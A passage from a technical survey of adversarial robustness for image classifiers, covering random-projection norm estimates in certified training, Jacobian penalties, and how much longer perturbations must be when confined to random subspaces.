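By the chi-square tail bound, a Gaussian estimate of an ℓ2 norm would need about 255 vectors for the same failure probability and relative error. The ratio of 1,075 to 255 is 4.2, a little below 4.9 because the two bounds depend differently on the error when it is this large.

There is no reason to use a random certificate in this example. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so passing 784 vectors through the network, one per pixel, gives the input term exactly, with less than half the work of 2,000 random vectors. Random vectors take less work than the exact calculation for large inputs because the number required grows only with $\log N$. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Even with ten million estimates, $\eta = 0.22$ and $\delta = 0.01$ would require only about 1,660 Cauchy vectors for the input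 terms, roughly 1% of the number needed for the exact calculation.

The drawback is a looser bound, because the upper limit on every norm increases by at least 28% and these increases compound from layer to layer. As with Gaussian projections, the guarantee requires fresh random vectors for each layer. Wong and colleagues do not report robust errors for this kind of certificate, so it is unknown how many images it could certify in a deep network.

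### Later training methods with Cauchy projections

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) used Cauchy projections in a more accurate training method. The method combines the convex relaxation with adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs that an attack has found. Here the attack also searches the relaxed region at a hidden layer for a point that causes a misclassification, and training adjusts the later layers to classify it correctly. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the method certified 60.5% of test images with an ordinary accuracy of 78.4%, compared with 53.9% and 68.3% for the ResNet of Wong and colleagues.

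Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, adopted this layerwise training and explained how it uses the projections. The relaxed region at layer $i$ is the set of points $a_i + A_i e$, where every entry of $e$ lies between −1 and 1. The attack needs only products of $A_i$ with vectors, which take little compute. The upper and lower limits on each unit require the ℓ1 norm of the corresponding row of $A_i$, which Cauchy projections estimate.

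The matrix $A_i$ has one column for each input coordinate and one for each earlier straddling ReLU, so a single ℓ1 norm covers the input term and all the ReLU terms. Xu and colleagues keep one running sketch and add fresh Cauchy noise at each ReLU layer, so the whole network needs only $r$ vectors instead of $r$ new ones for every layer. This works because the ℓ1 norms of separate blocks add up. Under ℓ2 attacks, one sketch can't cover both the input term and the ReLU terms, because the input term needs Gaussian vectors.

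They introduce a penalty that makes the network's output stable around images it misclassifies, even though these images can't count as certified. The share of images certified at 2/255 rose to 62.8%, from roughly 59% in their own run of the layerwise method, while accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.7%. For the final certificates, they used an exact solver where simpler checks failed, so the projections again affected only training.

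### What certified training uses now

Most current methods for ℓ∞ perturbations avoid the norm estimates by using interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks only the range of each unit. If each input to a layer can change by at most the corresponding entry of a vector $\rho$, the outputs can change by at most $|W|\rho$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the layer's weights. In the first layer every entry of $\rho$ is $\varepsilon$, so the bound for a unit with weight vector $w$ is exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.

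IBP overestimates in later layers because taking absolute values layer by layer prevents weights from cancelling. Suppose two linear units compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and the output is their sum. The output is $2x_1$, whose weight vector has ℓ1 norm 2, but IBP gives 4. A Cauchy projection would give a noisy estimate of the 2. IBP's bound is too high but always valid, and computing it takes about as much work as one extra pass through the network.

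Bounds this loose certify little in an ordinary network, but a network trained with them can learn weights for which they are tight. Such a network is often more robust than one trained with a tighter relaxation, though not at every budget. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared the method of Wong and colleagues with three kinds of interval-based training. Wong's method was the best of the four on CIFAR-10 at small ℓ∞ budgets, including 2/255, but it did not scale to Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. Adversarial training without a certificate did better than all four on CIFAR-10. Its error rate was up to 25 percentage points lower on unperturbed images and up to 15 points lower under a strong attack.

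Two newer methods narrow this gap by applying IBP less strictly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out how they work. SABR computes the intervals only over a small box around a perturbation that an attack has found, and not over the whole norm ball. MTL-IBP trains on a mixture of two losses,

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on the guaranteed bound. Neither training loss is an upper bound on the worst case any more (unless $\alpha = 1$), so a separate verifier has to certify the finished network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) adds a further term to both methods, which pulls the network towards the outputs of a second one that was trained only against attacks.

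*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares SABR and MTL-IBP with plain IBP and with CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with a tighter relaxation. It keeps only the trained networks that no other network beats on both ordinary and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, all of these networks came from SABR or MTL-IBP, and SABR generally had the highest ordinary accuracy. The two methods also led on Tiny ImageNet, where SABR was better at high ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy.

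## Penalising a network's sensitivity with random projections

Relaxing every ReLU gives a bound that holds throughout the norm ball, but it takes a lot of computation and greatly reduces accuracy on unperturbed images. A method that needs less computation adds a penalty to the loss for large derivatives at the training image only, in the hope that the network will also be insensitive to small changes nearby. Random projections can estimate this penalty too, although the vectors they compress here have one entry per class instead of the one per input coordinate or hidden unit used in the relaxation.

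### The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian

Let $f(x)$ be the vector of scores for $K$ classes. Its Jacobian $J$ is a $K \times d$ matrix whose $k$-th row $J_k$ is the gradient of class $k$'s score. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by $J\delta$.

The Frobenius norm treats the matrix as one long vector and takes its Euclidean length:

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{k,i} J_{ki}^2}.$$

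For each row, $(J_k \cdot \delta)^2 \le \|J_k\|_2^2\,\|\delta\|_2^2$. Adding up the rows gives $\|J\delta\|_2 \le \|J\|_F\,\|\delta\|_2$, so a perturbation with ℓ2 norm at most $\varepsilon$ changes the scores by at most $\varepsilon\|J\|_F$ to first order.

To reach this limit, $\delta$ would have to be parallel to every row, which is usually impossible. The true first-order worst case is $\varepsilon$ times the largest singular value $\sigma_1$, which is the largest factor by which $J$ stretches any vector. The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}$, so it lies between $\sigma_1$ and $\sqrt K\,\sigma_1$.

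Suppose the two scores in the earlier network are the outputs of its two hidden units (up to a constant). At the image, both units are on and the rows of $J$ are (3, 4) and (4, −3). The rows are perpendicular and equally long, so both singular values are 5. A perturbation of length 0.4 in any direction therefore moves the scores by 2, but the bound from the Frobenius norm of 7.07 is 2.83.

Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, report that $\|J\|_F^2/\sigma_1^2$ was about 32 in an ordinary network for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The Frobenius norm was therefore about 5.7 times the spectral norm $\sigma_1$, and with 100 classes it can be at most 10 times as large. The two norms are equal only when $J$ has a single nonzero singular value. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure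 of Models Learning Sparse Data*, prove that such Jacobians are optimal under certain constraints when the training data are sparse.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, turn the norm into a distance. The gradient of a margin is the difference of two rows of $J$, so its length is at most $\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F$. If $m(x)$ is the margin over the closest rival, the nearest misclassified input is, to first order, at least

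$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F}$$

away. This resembles the certificate for Lipschitz-bounded networks, with $\|J\|_F$ in place of $L$. But $L$ applies to every input, while $J$ describes the network only at $x$.

### One backward pass instead of one per class

Backpropagation gives the gradient of a single number with respect to all inputs in one pass. Computing $J$ row by row therefore takes $K$ passes, which means 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replace them with one. They draw a random direction $v$ from the unit sphere in the $K$-dimensional output space, backpropagate from the single number $v \cdot f(x)$ to get $v^\top J$, and use the estimate

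$$\|J\|_F^2 \approx K\,\|v^\top J\|_2^2.$$

To see why this works, expand the square:

$$\|v^\top J\|_2^2 = \sum_{k,l} v_k v_l\,(J_k \cdot J_l).$$

The squares $v_k^2$ add up to 1 and by symmetry all have the same mean, $1/K$. For $k \ne l$, $v_k v_l$ has mean 0, because changing the sign of $v_k$ leaves the distribution of $v$ unchanged. Only the terms $\|J_k\|_2^2/K$ remain, and they add up to $\|J\|_F^2/K$. (One formula in the paper omits the factor $K$, but the training algorithm includes it.)

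Hoffman and colleagues also derived the variance of the estimate. In terms of the singular values, the variance relative to the squared mean is

$$\frac{2}{K+2}\left(K\,\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2} - 1\right) \le \frac{2(K-1)}{K+2}.$$

For ten classes, the upper limit on the relative variance is 1.5, which is a standard deviation of 122% of the true value, so a single estimate can be very poor. The estimate is noisiest when $J$ has only one nonzero singular value and exact when all the singular values are equal. In the example with two units, every $v$ gives $2 \times 25 = 50$, the correct squared norm. The estimate is therefore most reliable when the Frobenius norm is least informative about the worst case.

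Training tolerates the noise, as it does in the relaxation, because each weight update averages over images with separate draws of $v$. With 100 images of similar sensitivity, the standard deviation falls to 12% or less. On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues compared exact training with training on one and three projections, using five runs of each, and found no noticeable difference in test accuracy or the final size of the Jacobian.

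Training with one projection took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training on MNIST, and at most about twice as long in the other experiments. Part of the extra computation comes from differentiating the penalty with respect to the weights, which requires backpropagating through a gradient. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori had already used the same projection in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), but they used it to improve ordinary accuracy and did not analyse the error of the estimate.

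Random vectors can also be applied on the input side. If the entries of $z$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean of $\|Jz\|_2^2$ is again $\|J\|_F^2$. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses this identity with random signs to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have large Jacobians. The identity also explains why penalising the effect of random noise on the outputs amounts to penalising the Frobenius norm, as *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) argues. In the CIFAR-100 network above, however, a perturbation in the worst direction moves the scores about ten times as far as typical noise of the same length.

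### How much the penalty helps under attack

The penalty reduces the Jacobian at test images. The table gives Hoffman and colleagues' results for small convolutional networks, with two common forms of regularisation for comparison. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random units during training.

| Regularisation | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm of J | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm of J |
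|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |

Hoffman and colleagues then attacked their networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that increase the loss, and with the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest successful perturbation. On MNIST, the penalty alone protected better than adversarial training. That comparison favoured the penalty, because the adversarial training used one-step perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, while PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.125. On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but combining it with adversarial training gave mixed results against PGD. On ImageNet, the penalty helped against both attacks but, surprisingly,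 not against random noise.

Hoffman and colleagues report that the penalty can typically double the distance to a successful attack without much loss of accuracy. On MNIST, the norm of the Jacobian was a quarter of its value with weight decay, so one would expect a larger gain. Some of that reduction presumably came from smaller scores. Dividing every score by ten divides both the Jacobian and the margins by ten, so every prediction and every attack stays the same.

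An independent comparison found much less benefit. Tsyganov and colleagues trained larger networks on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with two steps of PGD. Accuracy under attack was 11.7% without a penalty and 13.3% with the Frobenius penalty. Their own penalty, which covers only the input coordinate that most influences the scores, gave 14.5%. On Tiny ImageNet the corresponding figures were 20.2%, 20.7% and 23.4%. Two-step PGD is a weak attack, so even these small gains might not hold under a stronger one.

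The direction of the gradients seems to matter as well as their size. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained networks to have small gradients that point the same way as those of an adversarially trained network. This worked better than penalising the whole Jacobian, but it requires a robust network whose gradients can be copied.

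### Ten projections in "Adversarial Boot Camp"

Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, use a similar penalty to avoid the many runs per image that randomized smoothing needs. They retrain an existing network $f$ into a new one, $\tilde f$, whose output on a single clean image should match the average output of $f$ over Gaussian noise. The loss is

$$\frac12\big\|\mathrm{softmax}(\tilde f(x)) - \mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\big\|_2^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|J\|_F^2,$$

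where softmax turns scores into probabilities, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $J$ is the Jacobian of $\tilde f$. The first term keeps the new network close to the old one, and needs no labels. The second makes it smoother.

Averaging a function over Gaussian noise changes it in the same way that heat spreads through a material. A small step of that process minimises a loss of this form, which justifies using the penalty. The derivation assumes that the images are spread evenly through the input space, which real images are not, so the trained network only roughly matches the averaged function.

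To estimate $\|J\|_F^2$, Campbell and colleagues cite the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma and Vempala's book. They draw $r = 10$ vectors $w_j$, each consisting of $K$ independent standard normal numbers divided by $\sqrt K$, and use

$$\|J\|_F^2 \approx \sum_{j=1}^{r} \|\nabla_x (w_j \cdot \tilde f(x))\|_2^2.$$

The lemma is stronger than necessary here, because the penalty depends only on the sum of the squared lengths of the columns of $J$. Ten projections would be far too few to preserve every column's length accurately.

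The scaling is correct only if $r = K$, because each squared norm has mean $\|J\|_F^2/K$ and the sum therefore has mean $(r/K)\|J\|_F^2$. Dividing the normal numbers by $\sqrt r$ instead of $\sqrt K$ would fix it. With ten projections, the formula is correct for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but gives a penalty 100 times too small for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. If the ImageNet experiment followed the published algorithm, which has the same scaling, its nominal $\sigma$ of 0.25 had the same effect in the penalty as a correctly scaled $\sigma$ of 0.025. On CIFAR-10, the projections save no computation, because ten backward passes would give the Jacobian exactly.

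Campbell and colleagues also avoid differentiating through a gradient. They replace each squared norm with

$$\left(\frac{w_j \cdot \tilde f(x + h\hat g_j) - w_j \cdot \tilde f(x)}{h}\right)^2,$$

where $\hat g_j$ is the gradient's direction scaled to length 1 and the step $h$ is 0.1. Training treats $\hat g_j$ as fixed, so ordinary backpropagation is enough.

Retraining took one pass over the data on ImageNet and five rounds of 200 passes on CIFAR-10. The new network classified an ImageNet picture in 0.011 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 0.093 seconds for randomized smoothing. The table gives the median distance to a successful attack, using PGD and a second attack, DDN. An ImageNet attack counts as successful when the correct class is no longer among the network's top five.

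| Network | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DDN | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Campbell and colleagues | 2.76 | 1.07 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Randomized smoothing | 2.68 | 1.21 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 3.56 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

DDN found shorter perturbations than PGD in every case, so its figures are better estimates of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Measured with DDN, the method increased the median distance by about 24% on ImageNet and 9% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet gain can't be credited to the penalty alone, because Campbell and colleagues also added noise to half of the ImageNet training images.

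They describe the new network as certified, but their guarantee assumes that it equals the Gaussian average exactly. For an exact average of probabilities, no perturbation shorter than

$$\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

can change the top class, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest averaged probabilities. A trained network only approximates the average, and nobody has bounded the error. The formula also can't detect a bad approximation. With $\sigma = 0.25$, any network that is nearly certain of its answer gets a radius of about 0.31, however abruptly its output changes nearby.

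### Why a small derivative is not a certificate

The same problem affects every penalty on derivatives at the training images. Consider a network with one input, whose margin is

$$m(x) = 1 - 100\,\max(x - 0.1,\ 0).$$

At $x = 0$ the margin is 1 and the derivative is 0, so the first-order formula gives an infinite safe distance. But the ReLU becomes active at $x = 0.1$, and the margin falls to 0 at $x = 0.11$. Varga and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a network can satisfy the penalty purely locally.

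Jakubovitz and Giryes compared the norm of a network's Jacobian at original images and at their adversarial versions. In an ordinary MNIST network, the average norm rose from 0.14 to 0.19. With a Jacobian penalty, it rose from 0.032 to 0.055. The penalty therefore kept the norm lower at the adversarial images too, but the relative increase was larger (75% compared with 34%), so the norm at the original image became a worse guide to the norm nearby.

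Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, reply to this objection with a bound that includes the missing information. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the most by which the margin can fall below its linear approximation, over all inputs and all perturbations of norm at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$m(x+\delta) \ge m(x) - \varepsilon\|\nabla m(x)\|_* - \omega(\varepsilon),$$

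and a positive right-hand side certifies the image. This is the bound for a linear classifier with an extra term for curvature. They also give the Lipschitz certificate from before, $\varepsilon < m(x)/L$, where $L$ is now the margin's own constant. In the example with one input, both bounds certify a distance of 0.01. The true distance is 0.11, but $\omega$ and $L$ allow for the steep part starting anywhere.

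A robust network thus needs large margins, small gradients and low curvature. The finite-difference step, which Campbell and colleagues took from this paper, helps with curvature because it compares outputs at two points, so the penalty grows if the slope increases between them. With a strong penalty on CIFAR-10, the largest gradient that Finlay and Oberman found by sampling fell from 122 to 1.3, and their estimate of $\omega(0.5)$ fell from 1.80 to 0.02. So in practice the penalty flattened the network well beyond isolated points.

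Their method penalises the gradient of the loss and needs no random projections because the loss is a single number. Against ℓ∞ attacks, they penalise the squared ℓ1 norm of that gradient. The table compares this method with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and its estimated bounds are meant as upper limits on the error under attack.

| Training | Ordinary error | Attacked, 2/255 | Estimated bound, 2/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Estimated bound, 8/255 | Hours |
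|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.4% | 70.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 2.1 |
| Weak penalty | 6.5% | 24.9% | 19.4% | 70.4% | 100% | 5.2 |
| Strong penalty | 9.0% | 18.5% | 20.7% | 58.7% | 55.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 16.0% | 53.9% | 100% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 26.6% | 46.0% | 58.3% | 12.1 |

The penalty removed most of the vulnerability at 2/255 in half the training time of adversarial training. But all three error rates were lower with adversarial training at 2/255 than with the strong penalty.

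In three places the error under attack exceeds its supposed upper limit, by 5.5 percentage points for the weak penalty. The inequality itself is correct, but nobody can compute $\omega$ or $L$ exactly for a network of this size, so Finlay and Oberman sampled inputs and used a statistical model to extrapolate to the extremes. They call the resulting figures heuristic and note that these fail on some images. A high-probability certificate from random projections also involves chance, but that chance comes from random vectors with a known distribution, whereas the estimate here depends on whether the sampled inputs include any close to where the network is steepest.

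### Where gradient penalties stand now

Recent reviews do not treat these penalties as a source of guarantees. Luo and colleagues observe that the Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm over all inputs, so a penalty could in theory bound it by constraining the gradient everywhere. They also conclude that estimates based on extreme-value statistics, like those Finlay and Oberman use, scale well and are often close to the true value but provide no formal certificate.

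Without a certificate, the only evidence that a penalty works is that attacks failed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a stronger attack can overturn such evidence. Small gradients need particular caution because most attacks follow the gradient. If a defence merely hides the gradient, those attacks fail even though adversarial perturbations still exist. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this gradient masking. Finlay and Oberman tested for it with one attack that doesn't use gradients and another that searches further from the image, and found no sign that their networks depended on it.

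Opinions differ on how well penalties protect in practice. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) takes a favourable view, reporting that one gradient regularisation method, Deep Defense, outperformed adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, Deep Defense penalises small estimated adversarial perturbations rather than the Jacobian's norm, so this result is weak evidence about random projections. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) credits adversarial training with the strongest empirical robustness and randomized smoothing with the best guarantees, which fits the comparisons above better.

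The choice of activation function may explain some of the disagreement. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) replaced ReLUs with smooth functions and tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Accuracy under attack rose by roughly 23% for networks trained with a gradient penalty, but by only 1% for adversarially trained ones. This is likely because a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so the gradient at an image doesn't reflect units that a small perturbation would switch on. A smooth function's slope changes gradually, so the penalty can act on those units too.

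## Adversarial perturbations confined to a random subspace

The mathematics that lets random projections estimate a norm quickly also shows how much longer an adversarial perturbation must be if the attacker can change the input only in a few random directions. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) found that the perturbation must be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as an unrestricted one, where $d$ is the input dimension and $m$ is the number of directions. This holds when the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes have equal scores, is nearly flat. The result helps explain why a classifier can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail against a tiny chosen perturbation.

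Fawzi and colleagues compare three kinds of perturbation, all measured in the ℓ2 norm. A worst-case perturbation may point in any direction. Random noise points in one random direction, and only its length can vary. Semi-random noise lies in a random $m$-dimensional subspace, within which the attacker picks the best perturbation. It reduces to random noise when $m = 1$ and to the worst case when $m = d$.

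### The factor for a flat boundary

Let $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ be the margin over a rival class (the letter $m$ now stands for the dimension of the subspace). The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary points straight against $w$ and has length

$$D = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Now suppose that the perturbation $v$ must lie in a subspace $S$, and let $P_S w$ be the orthogonal projection of $w$ onto $S$. The rest of $w$ is perpendicular to everything in $S$, so $w \cdot v = P_S w \cdot v$. The attacker therefore faces a linear classifier with the shorter weight vector $P_S w$, and the shortest perturbation has length

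$$D_S = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|P_S w\|_2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D_S}{D} = \frac{\|w\|_2}{\|P_S w\|_2}.$$

With the weights (3, 4, 12) and a margin of 5, $D$ is $5/13 \approx 0.38$. An attacker who can change only the first two coordinates needs a perturbation of length 1, because the weights (3, 4) have length 5. An attacker who can change only the last two needs a perturbation of length about 0.40, which is close to $D$ because those coordinates include the largest weight.

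When the subspace is random, $\|P_S w\|_2/\|w\|_2$ has the same distribution as the length of the first $m$ coordinates of a random unit vector, as Dasgupta and Gupta observed. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have equal means, so the first $m$ squares add up to $m/d$ on average. When $m$ is fairly large, their sum is nearly always close to that average, so $D_S/D$ is close to $\sqrt{d/m}$.

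The theorem makes this precise. For a linear classifier with $K$ classes and a random $m$-dimensional subspace, with probability at least $1 - 2(K+1)\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac dm} \ \le\ \frac{D_S}{D} \ \le\ \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac dm},$$

where $D$ and $D_S$ now refer to the nearest boundary with any rival class. With $t = \ln(1/\delta)/m$, the constants are

$$\zeta_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 2\sqrt t + 2t}, \qquad \zeta_2 = \frac{1}{\max\big(e^{-1-2t},\ 1 - \sqrt{2 - 2e^{-2t}}\big)}.$$

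The proof uses Dasgupta and Gupta's tail bounds, which are the same as those for a Gaussian sketch with $m$ projections. Requiring each bound to be at most $\delta$ gives $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$, and a union bound extends the result to all the classes.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with $d = 3{,}072$ and ten classes. A probability of 99% requires $\delta \approx 0.00045$.

| Dimension of subspace, m | √(d/m) | Range with 99% probability |
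|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 12 to 200,000 |
| 30 | 10.1 | 6.4 to 21.6 |
| 300 | 3.2 | 2.7 to 3.9 |

An attacker restricted to 30 random directions, about 1% of the total, needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the worst-case one. If the worst-case perturbation is far too small to see, the longer one may be invisible too.

At $m = 1$, 55 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. For a single flat boundary, the factor is about $55/|Z|$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The factor has a median of 82 and lies between about 28 and 880 in 90% of draws. Its mean is infinite because some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary.

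### Why random noise rarely finds the boundary

In high dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to $w$. For CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/55$, so the angle is about 89°. Random noise therefore moves an input almost entirely parallel to the boundary, whereas an adversarial perturbation moves it directly towards the boundary.

The distance to the boundary also affects how large random noise must be to cross it. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proves that for a network with random weights, a perturbation of length about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$ is usually enough to change the sign of the output. If the boundary is also fairly flat, random noise must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long, or roughly as long as the image itself. But the constants are loose. For a fully connected network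 with 3,072 inputs and sigmoid-like activations, a 99% guarantee requires a perturbation nearly a quarter as long as the image. For convolutional networks, the guarantee depends on the number of channels per pixel, so it is of little use for colour photographs, which have three.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bound the probability that noise succeeds. If the boundary is flat and at distance $D$, and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius $\rho \ge D$, a random perturbation crosses the boundary with probability at most

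$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{D^2}{\rho^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For CIFAR-10 and noise up to ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation, this is about one in ten million. A tester could try thousands of noisy copies of an image and see no sign that a perturbation a tenth as long would change the prediction.

They tested this on networks that each distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, with a median test accuracy of 95.8%. A gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of test images, and for each of those images they tried 2,000 random perturbations. At least one of the 2,000 changed the prediction for 0.17% of images when the perturbations were up to twice as long as the successful attack, 2.6% when they were up to five times as long, and 41% when they were up to ten times as long. Two ImageNet networks were more resistant, with shares of 2.5% and 1.4% at ten times the length.

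These results confirm that noise is much less effective than an attack, but the formula greatly underestimates how often noise succeeds. It predicts that noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation would change the classification of only about 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, even with 2,000 attempts per image. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the attack searched along a single direction, which may not lead to the nearest point of the boundary. If the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary threefold, the noise was 30 times as long as the true distance, and 2,000 attempts would almost always succeed. Curvature may also contribute, because its effects on the score need not cancel across coordinates as the first-order effects do.

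Sutton and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images. Like Goodfellow and colleagues, they found that this gave little protection against attacks, and accuracy fell considerably. They add that the difference between the effects of noise and attacks depends on images lying some distance from the boundary. If the typical distance shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, random noise can still push images across the boundary with a constant probability.

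Their further conclusion, that certifying robustness with random noise takes exponentially many samples, is less convincing. Randomized smoothing uses much longer noise. With $\sigma = 0.25$, noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of $0.25 \times 55 \approx 14$, about a hundred times the usual radius of 36/255. This noise crosses a flat boundary at that radius 29% of the time for any $d$, so an ordinary number of samples is enough to estimate the distance to the boundary.

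### Curved boundaries

A deep network's boundary is not flat, and a restricted attacker has to travel further to reach it, so the boundary can curve further away over that distance. To measure the curvature, Fawzi and colleagues consider each point on the boundary between two classes and find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on that side. They keep the smaller of the two radii. The curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, so it is 0 for a flat boundary and $1/R$ for a sphere of radius $R$.

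A rough calculation shows how small $\kappa$ must be. The restricted perturbation has length $\sqrt{d/m}\,D$ and runs mostly parallel to the surface's tangent plane. Over a distance $s$ along that plane, a surface with curvature $\kappa$ departs from it by about $\kappa s^2/2$. Setting $s \approx \sqrt{d/m}\,D$ gives a departure of about $\kappa D^2 d/(2m)$, which is small compared with $D$ only if $\kappa D$ is small compared with $m/d$.

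The theorem accordingly requires

$$\kappa D_k \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac md$$

for every rival class $k$ whose boundary is close enough to matter, where $D_k$ is the distance to that boundary. Then, with probability at least $1 - 4(K+2)\delta$,

$$0.875\,\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac dm} \ \le\ \frac{D_S}{D} \ \le\ 1.45\,\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac dm}.$$

The condition applies to each pair of classes separately because sharp corners occur where three classes meet, even in a linear classifier.

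The condition is very strict. For CIFAR-10 with $m = 30$ and 99% probability, the radius of curvature must be at least about 2,450 times the distance to the boundary. With $m = 1$, it must be nearly a trillion times that distance. The theorem also assumes a smooth boundary, but the boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet at creases. No ball inside the narrower side can touch a crease, so $\kappa$ is infinite there. The result explains why the law might hold for real networks, but measurements are needed to establish that it does.

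### Measurements on trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues measured $D_S/D$ for 1,000 images per network, with a new random subspace for each image, and divided it by $\sqrt{d/m}$. A result of 1 means perfect agreement with the law. The table shows means and standard deviations.

| Network and data | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
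| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The measurements agree closely with the law. For CIFAR-10, $d/100$ is about 31 dimensions, and the perturbations were on average 11 times as long as the worst case, where the law predicts 10. Even a flat boundary would give a mean of about 1.02 times the prediction, so curvature and imperfect searches together account for the remaining excess of about 8%. The smallest subspaces measured had 1% of the dimensions, so the measurements do not test the law for a single random direction.

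Fawzi and colleagues could not measure $\kappa$ in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, each containing the worst-case direction and one random direction. The boundary looked almost flat except where several classes met. But these slices can easily miss a few directions in which the boundary bends sharply.

They also tried a partly random subspace, made up of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. Its dimension was about 1/228 of the image's. A combination too faint to see made the network misclassify a photograph.

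### Subspaces aligned with the boundary

The $\sqrt{d/m}$ law requires the subspace to be chosen independently of $w$, just as a sketching matrix must be chosen independently of the vector it sketches. Otherwise, a single direction along $w$ can reach the worst case, while a 3,071-dimensional subspace perpendicular to $w$ is useless.

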